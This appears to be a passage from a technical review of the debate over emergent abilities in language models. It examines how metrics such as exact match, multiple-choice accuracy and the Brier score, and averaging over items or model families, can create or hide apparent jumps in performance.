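### LaMDA under the Brier score

Schaeffer and colleagues ran such a test on LaMDA because BIG-Bench had published its outputs. They picked tasks on which the LaMDA models showed emergence under multiple-choice accuracy. When they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which improves with every increase in the probability of the right option, the jumps disappeared.

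Like the GPT-3 rescoring, this is direct evidence for the claim about metrics. It also extends the claim to tasks that don't require a model to get a long string of tokens right. This matters because Wei and colleagues had said that a lack of partial credit could not explain emergence on classification tasks.

The sample is small, however. Wei's list has eight BIG-Bench tasks on which abilities first emerged in LaMDA, and the Brier score doesn't apply to those where the model writes out its answer, such as unscrambling words. Berti and colleagues count three tasks on which changing the metric removed the jump. They add that one task, matching Swahili proverbs with English ones, showed no emergence under multiple-choice accuracy either. Wei's list includes this task as emergent in LaMDA, so the two groups disagreed about whether there was a jump to remove.

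### Jumps made on purpose

In their last group of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues switched from language models to image models. They knew of no reports of abrupt abilities in these models, so if they could produce such an ability by changing the metric, the metric would be the only plausible cause.

One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a small set of numbers and then try to rebuild it. The authors trained autoencoders of different sizes on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs. The average squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new metric, the share of the $M$ test images whose error was below a cutoff $c$:

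$$\text{Reconstruction}_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\lVert x_n-\hat{x}_n\rVert^2 < c\right]$$

Here $x_n$ is the original image, $\hat{x}_n$ is the rebuilt one, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With cutoffs of 0.003 and 0.004, the smaller networks scored near zero and scores rose abruptly for the larger ones. To see why, suppose four networks have average errors of 0.006, 0.005, 0.004 and 0.003, and the error on every image is close to its network's average. With a cutoff of 0.0035, the first three networks rebuild almost no images accurately enough to count and the last rebuilds almost all of them accurately enough, although each step in size reduced the average error by the same amount.

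The other two experiments used all-or-nothing scoring, as exact match does. Schaeffer and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, and gave credit only if every image in a sequence was right. Accuracy rose steadily with model size on single images but jumped on sequences of three. They did the same with LeNet, an early image-recognition network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The paper's text describes sets of one to five digits, while the graph shows sets of six, eight and ten, though the principle is the same for any number.

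These experiments prove that a metric can create an apparent emergent ability in a model that improves gradually, but not that metrics created the published ones, because other causes could produce curves of the same shape. The image experiments included a measurement of the underlying progress, which was smooth. Concluding that a metric created the apparent emergence in a published language task requires the same measurement for that task.

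The paper places each artificial jump beside a published one that looks like it, but the resemblance can mislead. It compares the Omniglot curve with GPT-3's scores on MMLU. The Omniglot jump came from giving credit only for a complete set, but that rule can't explain the MMLU curve, because MMLU marks every question separately. If a metric produced the MMLU jump, it must have done so through the threshold within each multiple-choice question. The cutoffs for the photographs also differ from the usual case, because the authors chose them to produce a jump.

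Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that emergent abilities "may be" products of the researcher's choice of metric, because one choice can create an emergent ability and another can remove it. The premise is true, but it is equally compatible with the opposite conclusion, because a metric can also hide a real jump. If a model suddenly learned one BIG-Bench task, its average score over 200 tasks would rise by half a point at most. A smooth curve is therefore evidence against a jump only if the metric is sensitive to the ability in question.

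### Jumps by chance

In their discussion, Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that researchers who examine enough curves will find some that jump by chance, a problem statisticians call multiple comparisons. The preprint estimates that BIG-Bench has about a million combinations, from at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. But 220 × 40 × 10 is 88,000, less than a tenth of that. The error is still in the published version.

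Even 88,000 overstates how many combinations of task, metric and model family researchers searched. BIG-Bench has about 40 preferred metrics, but Ye and colleagues note that each task has only one. The emergent BIG-Bench tasks on Wei's list involve only three model families (GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM). With one metric per task, 220 tasks and three families make 660 combinations.

That is still enough for luck to have some effect. If every model were guessing on a 100-question test with four options per question, about one in 60 would score at least 35 percent, compared with an expected 25 percent. Among 660 combinations, this would produce around ten apparent rises in the largest model. Small gains on short tests are therefore suspect, which is why Ye and colleagues dropped every subtask with fewer than 100 questions. But a guessing model practically never reaches 60 percent on such a test, so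 luck with the questions cannot explain the large jumps.

A jump caused by lucky guesses should vanish when the test is repeated with new questions, but one caused by a threshold metric should return every time. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected fresh outputs from GPT-3, the jump in exact match on arithmetic came back, which is evidence against luck as the explanation for their main example.

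### How much the authors claim

In the May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues write that the choice of metric is "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. On the same page, they write that the abilities reported so far are probably mirages, but emphasise that they are not claiming large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because all the reported cases could be artifacts while real ones remain undiscovered. But the word "wholly" is much stronger than the tests support. Of the 118 tasks that Wei lists from BIG-Bench and MMLU, 42 first emerged in PaLM and 51 in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model. Schaeffer and colleagues could not query either model family. They changed the metric while keeping a language model's outputs fixed only for two arithmetic tasks in GPT-3 and a handful of multiple-choice tasks in LaMDA.

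The NeurIPS version is more careful. In the same place, Schaeffer and colleagues now write that metric choice is "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities", and the disclaimer opens a new section on limitations. There they also concede that the best metric arguably depends on what people want from a model, and that they know of no study on whether human judgement has thresholds. They discuss a rival account by Caballero and colleagues, in which the power law for a task can break at some scale, so that progress really does change pace. In the preprint they had contrasted this account with their own, but in the published version they accept that both could be true, with some abilities appearing abruptly and others only seeming to because of the metric.

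## Why multiple-choice accuracy can jump or stall

The argument about long answers covers only part of the evidence for emergence. The mirage paper notes that the reported jumps are most common under multiple-choice accuracy. A multiple-choice answer may be a single token, such as the letter C. Raising $p$ to the power of $L$ changes nothing when $L$ is 1, so these jumps need a different explanation.

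Some testing programs compare the full text of the options instead of their letters. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a procedure in which the program computes the probability of each option's text given the question, adjusts it for the number of characters, and marks the question as right if the correct option has the highest adjusted probability. An option can be many tokens long, but the model never has to write them. Longer text makes wrong options less probable as well as correct ones, so length alone does not push the score towards zero as it does under exact match, and small models stay near chance level.

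### The highest-probability threshold

Multiple-choice accuracy counts a question as right whenever the model gives the correct option the highest probability, however small its lead. The table shows two hypothetical four-option questions, each answered by a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

| Question and model | Correct option | Wrong options | Answer | Loss on correct option | Brier score |
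|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close contest, smaller model | 0.24 | 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 | wrong | 1.43 | 0.770 |
| Close contest, larger model | 0.26 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | right | 1.35 | 0.730 |
| Strong rival, smaller model | 0.30 | 0.28, 0.21, 0.21 | right | 1.20 | 0.657 |
| Strong rival, larger model | 0.40 | 0.45, 0.08, 0.07 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.574 |

In the close contest, the correct option's probability rises by two percentage points and the accuracy score goes from 0 to 1. Both models are nearly guessing, and the Brier score barely changes. If many of the questions that a small model gets wrong are this close, a slight improvement on every question can raise accuracy a lot.

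In the example with the strong rival, the larger model gives almost no probability to two of the options, whose combined probability falls by 0.27. The correct option gains 0.10 and the rival gains 0.17. The loss and the Brier score both improve, but the answer changes from right to wrong. A wrong option that reflects a common misconception might gain probability in this way. With enough such questions, accuracy stalls or falls while the continuous metrics keep improving.

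The Brier score therefore does not determine the answer, although it does limit the possibilities. For one question it can be rewritten as

$$\text{Brier} = 1 - 2p_{\text{correct}} + \sum_i p_i^2$$

where the sum runs over all the options. If the correct option has the highest probability, the sum of squares is at most $p_{\text{correct}}$, so the Brier score is at most $1 - p_{\text{correct}}$. With four options, that is never more than 0.75. If a rival is ahead, the Brier score cannot be lower than 0.5, a value it approaches when the correct option and the rival each have about half the probability. A four-option question with a Brier score above 0.75 is thus always wrong, and one below 0.5 is always right. Between those values the answer can be either, and three of the four rows in the table fall in that range.

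### The Brier score of a guess

A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of

$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75$$

With $k$ options, the same calculation gives $1 - 1/k$.

Many small models do worse than this without knowing any less. Take a model that ignores the question and always gives the same probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_4$ to options A to D. If the correct answer is equally often in each position, the model's average Brier score is

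$$1 - 2\times\tfrac{1}{4} + \sum_i q_i^2 = 0.5 + \sum_i q_i^2$$

The sum of squares is smallest when all four probabilities are equal, which brings the score back to 0.75. A model that always puts 0.70 on A and 0.10 on each of the others scores 1.02. One that always puts 0.40 on A and 0.20 on each of the others scores 0.78. Both always answer A and get 25 percent right. The second model scores better only because it puts less excess probability on A.

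In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue that a fall in the Brier score does not always mean progress on the task. On the two exam benchmarks they examined, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the correct answers are evenly distributed over the four positions, so a model that ignores the questions can lower its score to 0.75 but no further.

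A Brier score above 0.75 does not reliably show a lack of skill either. A model that puts all its probability on one option and is right 60 percent of the time scores 0 on the questions it gets right and 2 on the rest, for an average of 0.8. That is worse than the score for uniform guessing, even though the model's accuracy is well above the 25 percent expected by chance. The Brier score depends on both accuracy and confidence, so a curve above the guessing line is hard to interpret unless accuracy is shown alongside it.

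The line also moves if some answers are more common than others. If 40 percent of the correct answers were C and the rest were split evenly among the other options, a model that had learnt only these frequencies would score 0.72. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), a study of how well models predict people's survey answers and behaviour, avoids using accuracy partly because a model can often score well by always predicting the most common opinion.

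The loss on the correct option has the same weakness as the Brier score. The two models that always answer A have average losses of 1.82 and 1.44, against 1.39 for uniform guessing. Wei and colleagues found signs of this weakness in LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, the loss fell on wrong options as well as correct ones. They explain that larger models gave fewer probabilities close to 0 or 1, so fewer extremely low log-probabilities went into the averages. The average log-probabilities of correct and wrong options separated only at the scale where accuracy rose substantially.

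This weakens the case for hidden progress on those three tasks. Part of the early fall in loss came from the models becoming less overconfident, with little sign that they were getting better at telling correct options from wrong ones. The evidence is thin, since one of the tasks has only 32 questions. But it comes from the same model family whose jumps disappeared under the Brier score in the mirage paper. A smooth Brier curve is good evidence of gradual learning only where it lies below the guessing line.

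### From log-probability to accuracy

The three authors of the mirage paper returned to multiple-choice tests with six colleagues. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, asked why benchmark scores are so much harder to predict from compute than pre-training loss is. They traced how a testing program gets from the model's log-probability to an accuracy score:

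$$\ln p(\text{correct}) \;\rightarrow\; p(\text{correct}) \;\rightarrow\; \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)} \;\rightarrow\; \text{accuracy}$$

The program takes the log-probability of the correct option among everything the model could write and exponentiates it to get a probability. It divides this by the total probability of the listed options to get the correct option's share, then checks whether that share is the largest. The Brier score uses the same shares.

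The correct option's share is its probability divided by the total probability of all the options, so it also depends on the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong options 0.01, with the remaining 0.95 on other text. The correct option's share is 0.40, the largest of the four, so the answer is right. A larger model gives the correct option 0.20 and the wrong ones 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05. The correct option's probability is ten times higher, but its share falls to 0.33 and the answer is wrong because one of the other options is now more probable.

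To find out how much each step matters, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and their co-authors tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Some families consisted of models of different sizes, others of checkpoints of a single model. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the score at each step. A correlation of 1 means the score rises consistently with compute, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

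On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. Exponentiating the score did not change rank correlations, which depend only on order. Dividing the resulting probability by the total for the listed options reduced the proportion of questions above 0.75 to 40 percent. Converting the result into Brier scores had little or no further effect, but converting it into accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Across all combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, the correlations followed this order at least 82 percent of the time.

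The method itself causes part of the drop at the last step, because each model's accuracy on a single question is either zero or one. Cerebras-GPT, one of the five families, has seven models. If only the largest answers a question correctly, the rank correlation with compute is 0.61, below the 0.75 mark, even though the answer changed only once and in the expected direction. A low correlation for accuracy can therefore come from a single late change as well as from erratic behaviour. This objection does not apply to the division, where most of the correlation disappeared, because the scores before and after it are both continuous.

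A high correlation also does not show that larger models' scores can be predicted from those of smaller models. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues already had the results for whole model families and did not test such predictions. They acknowledge this and note that their results cover only tests in which a program compares the probabilities of listed options, not tests in which the model writes its own answer.

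### Probability on the wrong options

The division weakens the link with compute because the probabilities of the wrong options also change with scale. In the same experiments, models trained with more compute typically gave more probability to both the correct option and the wrong ones. This is probably because larger models are better at predicting what kind of answer fits. For example, a model that is better at predicting that the answer is a metal will give more probability to every metal among the options.

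However, when models gave the correct option about the same probability, the probability they gave the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. Even a perfect forecast of the correct option's probability would therefore not determine accuracy. If the correct option has 0.4 and three wrong options have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one wrong option has the remaining 0.6, the model answers incorrectly. With four options, a share above 0.5 guarantees a right answer and a share below 0.25 guarantees a wrong one, but a share in between can produce either. These shifts do not simply cancel out over a benchmark, because moving probability between two wrong options affects accuracy only if one of them can overtake the correct option.

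In a later experiment on a different question, *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and measured how much they gained from retrieval, in which software adds relevant passages to the prompt. Smaller models gained more when judged by the probability of the correct answer alone, but larger models gained more when judged by accuracy. The Brier score matched the error rate on the direction of these effects in five of six multiple-choice benchmarks, while the probability of the correct answer matched it in only one. Since the Brier score has no threshold, the reversal came not from a threshold but from comparing the correct answer with its competitors, the same step at which the earlier work found a break.

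The test's author chooses the wrong options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) points out that a model can get a question right by picking the least implausible option, without recognising the answer. It proposes pooling the options of several questions. With five questions of four options each, every question has 20 candidates, and the chance of guessing right falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 20. A model that recognises the correct answer still finds it, as long as nothing else in the pool answers the question, but a model that relied on elimination may not. The model size at which accuracy rises therefore depends on the wrong options as well as the subject of the test, and more plausible wrong options can increase that size.

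### What the wrong options change in the critique

The mirage paper illustrated its argument about multiple-choice accuracy with a task that has only two options. The model answers such a question correctly whenever the correct option's share of the probability exceeds 0.5. If that share rises steadily with model size, the answer changes from wrong to right once and stays right, and the threshold is the only source of distortion. With four options, the correct option's share can rise just as steadily while the answer switches between right and wrong, depending on whether any wrong option has a larger share.

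According to the 2023 argument, continuous metrics would make progress predictable as well as smooth. On multiple-choice tests, a continuous metric such as the Brier score removes the jumps that come from the threshold, but it does not make progress predictable. In the later study, the Brier score did almost nothing to restore the correlation with compute, because it is calculated from probability shares that already include the wrong options. The curve can therefore still rise, stall or dip in ways that compute does not explain.

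The log-probability of the correct option follows compute much more closely than accuracy does, but it ignores the wrong options, so it cannot show whether the model would choose the correct one. In the example with the strong rival, the loss fell from 1.20 to 0.92 even as the model's answer went from right to wrong. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that forecasts of smoother, task-specific losses need a fixed set of possible answers and leave open whether the loss tracks the performance people care about.

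How well loss predicts accuracy varies from task to task. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* adjusted its tasks and prompts so that loss would predict accuracy. On survey questions, loss then accounted for more than 40 percent of the variation in accuracy in 16 of 17 world regions. On psychological experiments, it reached that level in only 15 of 24.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest also forecasting the probability of every wrong option, separately for each question. They found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together, which gives some hope that the wrong options' probabilities follow trends. But they did not fit such trends, and with a spread of several orders of magnitude, it remains unclear whether anyone could extrapolate them accurately enough to predict when an answer will change.

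## Single questions and the averages over them

Published graphs of emergent abilities usually show an average over a whole benchmark rather than a single question. The shape of the averaged curve depends on how each answer changes with scale and on whether the answers change at the same model size or at different ones.

### Where the items switch

Suppose that each item in a benchmark switches once from wrong to right, at its own model size $N_i$, and stays right in every larger model. Real multiple-choice items sometimes switch back when a wrong option overtakes the correct one, but the simple case is enough to show the effect. For a benchmark of $M$ items, the aggregate curve is

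$$\text{accuracy}(N) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[N_i \le N]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if item $i$ has switched by size $N$ and 0 otherwise. The curve is a running count of switched items. It is steep where many items switch and flat where few do.

The table shows the scores of one model family on three imaginary benchmarks of 100 items.

| Parameters | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
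|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread switching points | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Clustered switching points | 0 | 2 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| No switches, all items improve together | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |

Each item on both benchmarks jumps from 0 to 1 at some model size. On the first benchmark, 25 items jump in each tenfold range of size, so the average rises steadily. On the second, 90 of the 100 items jump between 10 and 100 billion parameters, so the average rises sharply in that range.

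On the third benchmark, the chance of a right answer rises gradually and equally on all 100 items, yet the average is the same as on the first. Researchers would have to sample several answers to every item to tell the two benchmarks apart. At 10 billion parameters, the model would get the same half of the items right every time on the first benchmark, but would get every item right about half the time on the third.

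The spread of the switching points determines how steeply the average score rises. If they follow a bell curve on the logarithmic size axis, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ orders of magnitude, the score rises from 10 to 90 percent over about $2.56\,\sigma$ orders of magnitude. That is a 370-fold increase in size for $\sigma = 1$ and a 4.4-fold increase for $\sigma = 0.25$.

GPT-3's jump in accuracy on three-digit addition fits a $\sigma$ of about 0.5, which would mean that roughly two thirds of the sums switch from wrong to right within a tenfold range of model size. That is plausible because three-digit sums differ little in difficulty, but an unusually fast fall in the loss on sums could also explain the published scores.

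Clustering can have two causes. The items may be so alike that they all cross the threshold at about the same model size, even though the model improves slowly. Or they may all need one skill, such as carrying a digit, which the model acquires suddenly. The log-probability of the correct answers would rise smoothly in the first case and abruptly in the second, so clustering under exact match does not by itself support either side of the dispute.

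Wei and colleagues looked for spread within MMLU by splitting it into its four subject categories: humanities, social science, STEM and other. They compared the two largest models in each of the Gopher and Chinchilla families. In both families, the model with about 7 billion parameters scored near chance in all four categories. Social science showed the most emergence and STEM the least.

The MMLU jump therefore did not come from just one category. But each category averages over about 14 subjects, and the next larger model had 70 billion parameters for Chinchilla and 280 billion for Gopher. Answers to individual questions could have switched from wrong to right at any size within those gaps, all at once or one after another.

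### Many abrupt skills, one smooth loss

The pre-training loss is also an average, over an enormous number of tokens, so its smooth decline could hide many abrupt jumps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that it does, and derive the familiar power law from those jumps.

They make three assumptions. Predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first, and a larger model gets further down the list. Finally, the frequency with which prediction uses the quanta follows a power law. The $k$-th quantum on the list helps with a share

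$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

of all tokens, where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1.

In the simplest version, each token depends on a single quantum. The loss on a token is $b$ if the model lacks that quantum and a lower value $a$ if it has it. A model with the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

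The sum covers the quanta the model has not learned, and replacing it with an integral gives the expression on the right. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the model's size $N$, and the loss above the floor $a$ falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. This is the kind of power law Kaplan and colleagues measured, although no skill in the model improves gradually.

With an exponent close to the measured ones, say 0.083, learning a single quantum barely changes the average loss. The most common quantum would help with about 8 percent of tokens, and the thousandth with about one token in 22,000. After learning a thousand quanta, a model would still lack the right one for 54 percent of tokens, and after a million, for 30 percent. The average loss therefore falls slowly, in steps too small to see, even though performance on the tokens that need a particular quantum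 changes all at once.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on data they built to satisfy its assumptions. Each input was a string of zeros and ones. One part of the string selected one of 500 subtasks, and the network had to say whether the number of ones at three positions in the rest was odd or even. Each subtask used a different set of positions, and subtask frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. Small networks with a single hidden layer learned each subtask abruptly once their width or training data passed a rough threshold, and they learned the common subtasks before the rare ones. But the average loss followed a smooth power law. The jumps on subtasks appeared in the loss, so a threshold metric could not have created them.

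This proves that smooth averages can consist of jumps, but not that they do in language models. To investigate that, the researchers measured the loss of seven Pythia models, developed by the research group EleutherAI, on about 10 million tokens of text that the models had not seen in training. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model departed from the trend, and the researchers left it out of the fit.

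The loss on some individual tokens stayed high and then dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token "monogenic" if it depends on one quantum and "polygenic" if it depends on many. So even a single token's smooth loss curve can be a sum of small jumps.

This reading makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any gradual curve can count as highly polygenic. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. The sharp curves are not conclusive either. Each size of Pythia was trained only once, so a sudden drop on one token could be noise, and a search through 10 million curves of seven points each will find some steps by chance. Averaging several runs with different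 seeds at every size would test this.

The spread of losses across tokens also differs from the toy data. In the simplest version of the theory, every token has one of two losses, $a$ or $b$. The Pythia models had losses near zero on many tokens, and on more as model size increased, but the other losses did not cluster around a second value. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits, or 3.5 to 7 in the natural-logarithm units used so far.

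Michaud and colleagues also looked for the quanta themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those for which training would adjust the model's parameters in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, including one made up of places where the text continued a numerical sequence. If the theory holds, the sizes of the groups should follow a power law with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, which the researchers count as agreement because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The test is weak because slopes within 0.2 of the measured one, from −1.04 to −1.44, correspond to values of $\alpha$ from 0.04 to 0.44, and the top of that range is several times the exponent measured for Pythia.

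The amount of training text provides a stricter test. If a model must see a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, the theory implies that the loss falls with the amount of text with an exponent of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, which is always smaller than $\alpha$, the exponent for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 for parameters, so the theory predicts 0.071 for text, but they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds the same problem more generally. The theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper proposes a variant, the domino model, in which a network trained with a modern optimizer learns skills one after another at even intervals. This makes the two exponents equal, which is closer to the published measurements, although Kaplan and colleagues found a larger exponent for text than for parameters.

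Another extension, *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), relaxes the assumption that each skill is learned abruptly. In its model, networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. The same power law can therefore arise whether or not individual skills appear suddenly, so observing it does not reveal whether they do.

The quantization model matters to the metric-artifact critique even if its details are wrong. The critique starts from a per-token loss that falls smoothly, but the best evidence for this comes from general text, where the loss averages over so many skills that it would look smooth whether each skill improved gradually or suddenly. According to Michaud and colleagues, a task improves gradually if the quanta it needs are far apart on the list, and suddenly if it needs only one or if they are close together. These cases correspond to the evenly spread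 and clustered switching points discussed earlier, with skills in place of items.

### Opposite curves for easy and hard questions

In all the examples so far, no item gets worse with scale. If some items do, their losses can offset gains on others and keep the average flat, a possibility that neither the original claim nor the critique considered. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped the questions of tasks with reported emergence by difficulty and plotted each group separately. On hard questions, performance first fell with scale and then rose. On easy questions, it rose, fell and then improved steadily. The two patterns offset each other at first, so the overall score stagnated. It began to rise sharply when performance on the easy questions started improving again.

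Invented scores for five models of increasing size, on a test that is half easy and half hard, show how the cancellation works.

| Score (%) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 30 | 40 | 35 | 55 | 80 |
| Hard questions | 25 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| All questions | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 42.5 | 65 |

The bottom row stays flat near chance level and then rises steeply, the classic shape of an emergent ability. But performance on both halves of the test changes throughout. Between the third and fourth models, the score on the hard questions rises only a little more than it did one step earlier. Most of the sudden rise comes from the easy questions, where the score had been falling by five points and now rises by twenty.

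The average does not change here, so this flat stretch would remain on a larger test, unlike the zeros that small models score on exact match. A continuous metric would not necessarily help either, because averaging can cancel opposite trends in the Brier score as easily as in accuracy. Splitting up the questions reveals these trends.

The dip on hard questions may occur because a model with partial knowledge gives the highest probability to a plausible wrong option, and so does worse than guessing until it learns enough to reject that option. The dip on easy questions is harder to explain, since partial knowledge should help there.

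Part of the pattern could come from how the questions are sorted. Suppose small models guess, large models know the answers, and medium-sized models share biases that favour the correct option on some questions and a wrong one on others. If researchers ranked the questions by these same models' scores, questions where the biases helped would land in the easy group and questions where they hurt would land in the hard group. The easy curve would then have a hump at medium sizes and the hard curve a trough, and the two would tend to cancel when averaged. Ranking the questions by human performance would avoid this problem.

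Some cancellation also follows from arithmetic, since if one group of questions improves while the overall score stays flat, the rest must get worse. Wu and Lo's finding about timing is more informative. The overall score takes off when performance on the easy questions stops falling and starts to improve. A forecaster could watch for that change in models that still score near chance overall, where the ordinary average gives no warning.

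### Averages over many model families

Researchers can also average over models. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, objected that the evidence for emergence came from a handful of models, and looked for it in a much larger collection. Their data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on which the AI platform Hugging Face scored models under uniform conditions. In January 2024 they collected results for 1,186 models with between 10 million and 180 billion parameters, on six benchmarks:

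- ARC, with school science questions;
- HellaSwag and Winogrande, which test common sense;
- MMLU;
- GSM8K, with school mathematics problems;
- TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

For each benchmark, Sun and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of model size, with a constant shift up or down for each architecture, such as Llama or GPT-2. Size had a statistically significant effect on all six benchmarks, but they saw no flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. Winogrande and GSM8K gave nearly straight lines. The curves for ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU rose in waves, and TruthfulQA scores fell, rose and ended lower than they had started. Above about 7 billion parameters, the effect of size became hard to predict on four of the six benchmarks. The results were similar when they corrected for the uneven numbers of models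 per architecture.

Sun and Wang later published an extended version in *Neurocomputing*. As Berti and colleagues report in their survey, it adds 4,569 models from a later edition of the leaderboard, which uses six harder benchmarks: IFEval, BBH, MATH Lvl-5, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro. Again, no benchmark showed a sharp transition. On the harder benchmarks, gains became unpredictable only above about 84 billion parameters, and scores on three of them then declined. Sun and Wang call the overall pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

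The number of models is impressive, but pooling families could hardly have revealed the kind of jump that Wei and colleagues described, which occurs within a single family. If four families each jumped from 25 to 65 percent, at 3, 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters respectively, their average would rise from 25 to 35, 45, 55 and finally 65 percent. The pooled curve would have no sharp transition even though every family had one, for the same reason that evenly spread items give a gradual score.

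The shift for each architecture does not fix this, because it moves a family's curve up or down, and aligning the jumps would require moving the curves sideways. Architecture is also a poor stand-in for family, because developers can train the same architecture on different text and for different lengths of time. Llama alone accounted for 54 percent of the models in the 2024 data, and 63 percent of all the models were fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further after their original training.

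A curve pooled across model families can differ greatly from the trend within a single family. For example, when Sun and colleagues looked only at models without such further training, size had almost no visible effect on scores on MMLU, the benchmark on which Gopher's score had jumped.

The distribution of model sizes is another limitation. A fifth of the 1,186 models had between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters, practically a single size. Only about 13 percent had more than 13 billion, although GPT-3's jump in addition and Gopher's on MMLU ended at sizes far above that. The unpredictability that Sun and colleagues report for larger models may be partly due to the small number of such models.

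Some of the smoothness comes from how the data were fitted and plotted. The fitted curves are smooth by design, so they would round off any step in the data. The logarithmic score axis also flattens jumps, as it did in the mirage paper's graph of GPT-3's arithmetic. If each model is ten times the size of the last and they score 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 percent, the scores form a straight line on such an axis. The near-straight line for GSM8K could therefore look emergent on a linear axis. Sun and colleagues also report that the MMLU curve stayed flat until about 1.3 billion parameters.

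Gradual pooled curves don't confirm the critique either, although Sun and colleagues see agreement with it for smaller models. The leaderboard uses scores such as accuracy, which should produce apparent jumps according to the critique. If none appear in the pooled data, the most likely reason is the mixture of model families, which would smooth out both real jumps and those created by the metric.

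The leaderboard shows that models in general do not acquire these abilities at a common parameter count. Size alone gives little indication of how well an unfamiliar model will do on MMLU. Sun and colleagues write that their findings do not necessarily negate the concept of emergent abilities. Testing that concept on the same data would require a separate curve for each model family, and a family with four sizes, like the GPT-3 models in the mirage paper, supplies only four points.

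## When a jump belongs to the model and not to the metric

The two sides have no agreed test for a real jump, so even a model family with hundreds of sizes would not settle their dispute. The mirage paper treats a jump as an artifact if a continuous metric smooths it out, while its critics point to scores that still climb steeply. Both arguments depend on the shape of a graph, which changes with the choice of axes.

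### Steepness depends on the scale

The table shows the scores of one imaginary model family on a single task, expressed on two scales.

| Parameters | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale (%) | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Second scale (%) | 0.002 | 1.4 | 50 | 98.6 | 99.998 |

The second row is calculated from the first with the formula $s^5/(s^5+(1-s)^5)$, where $s$ is the score as a fraction. The formula can be inverted, so the two rows contain the same information, and they rank the models in the same order. Yet progress looks steady in the first row and looks like a leap around 10 billion parameters in the second. A power higher than 5 would make the leap sharper.

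Any continuously rising curve can be made into a straight line by replacing each value on the vertical axis with the logarithm of the model size at which the family reaches it. Steepness alone is therefore not evidence of a real jump, and a gentle slope on one scale does not show that a steep slope on another was an illusion.

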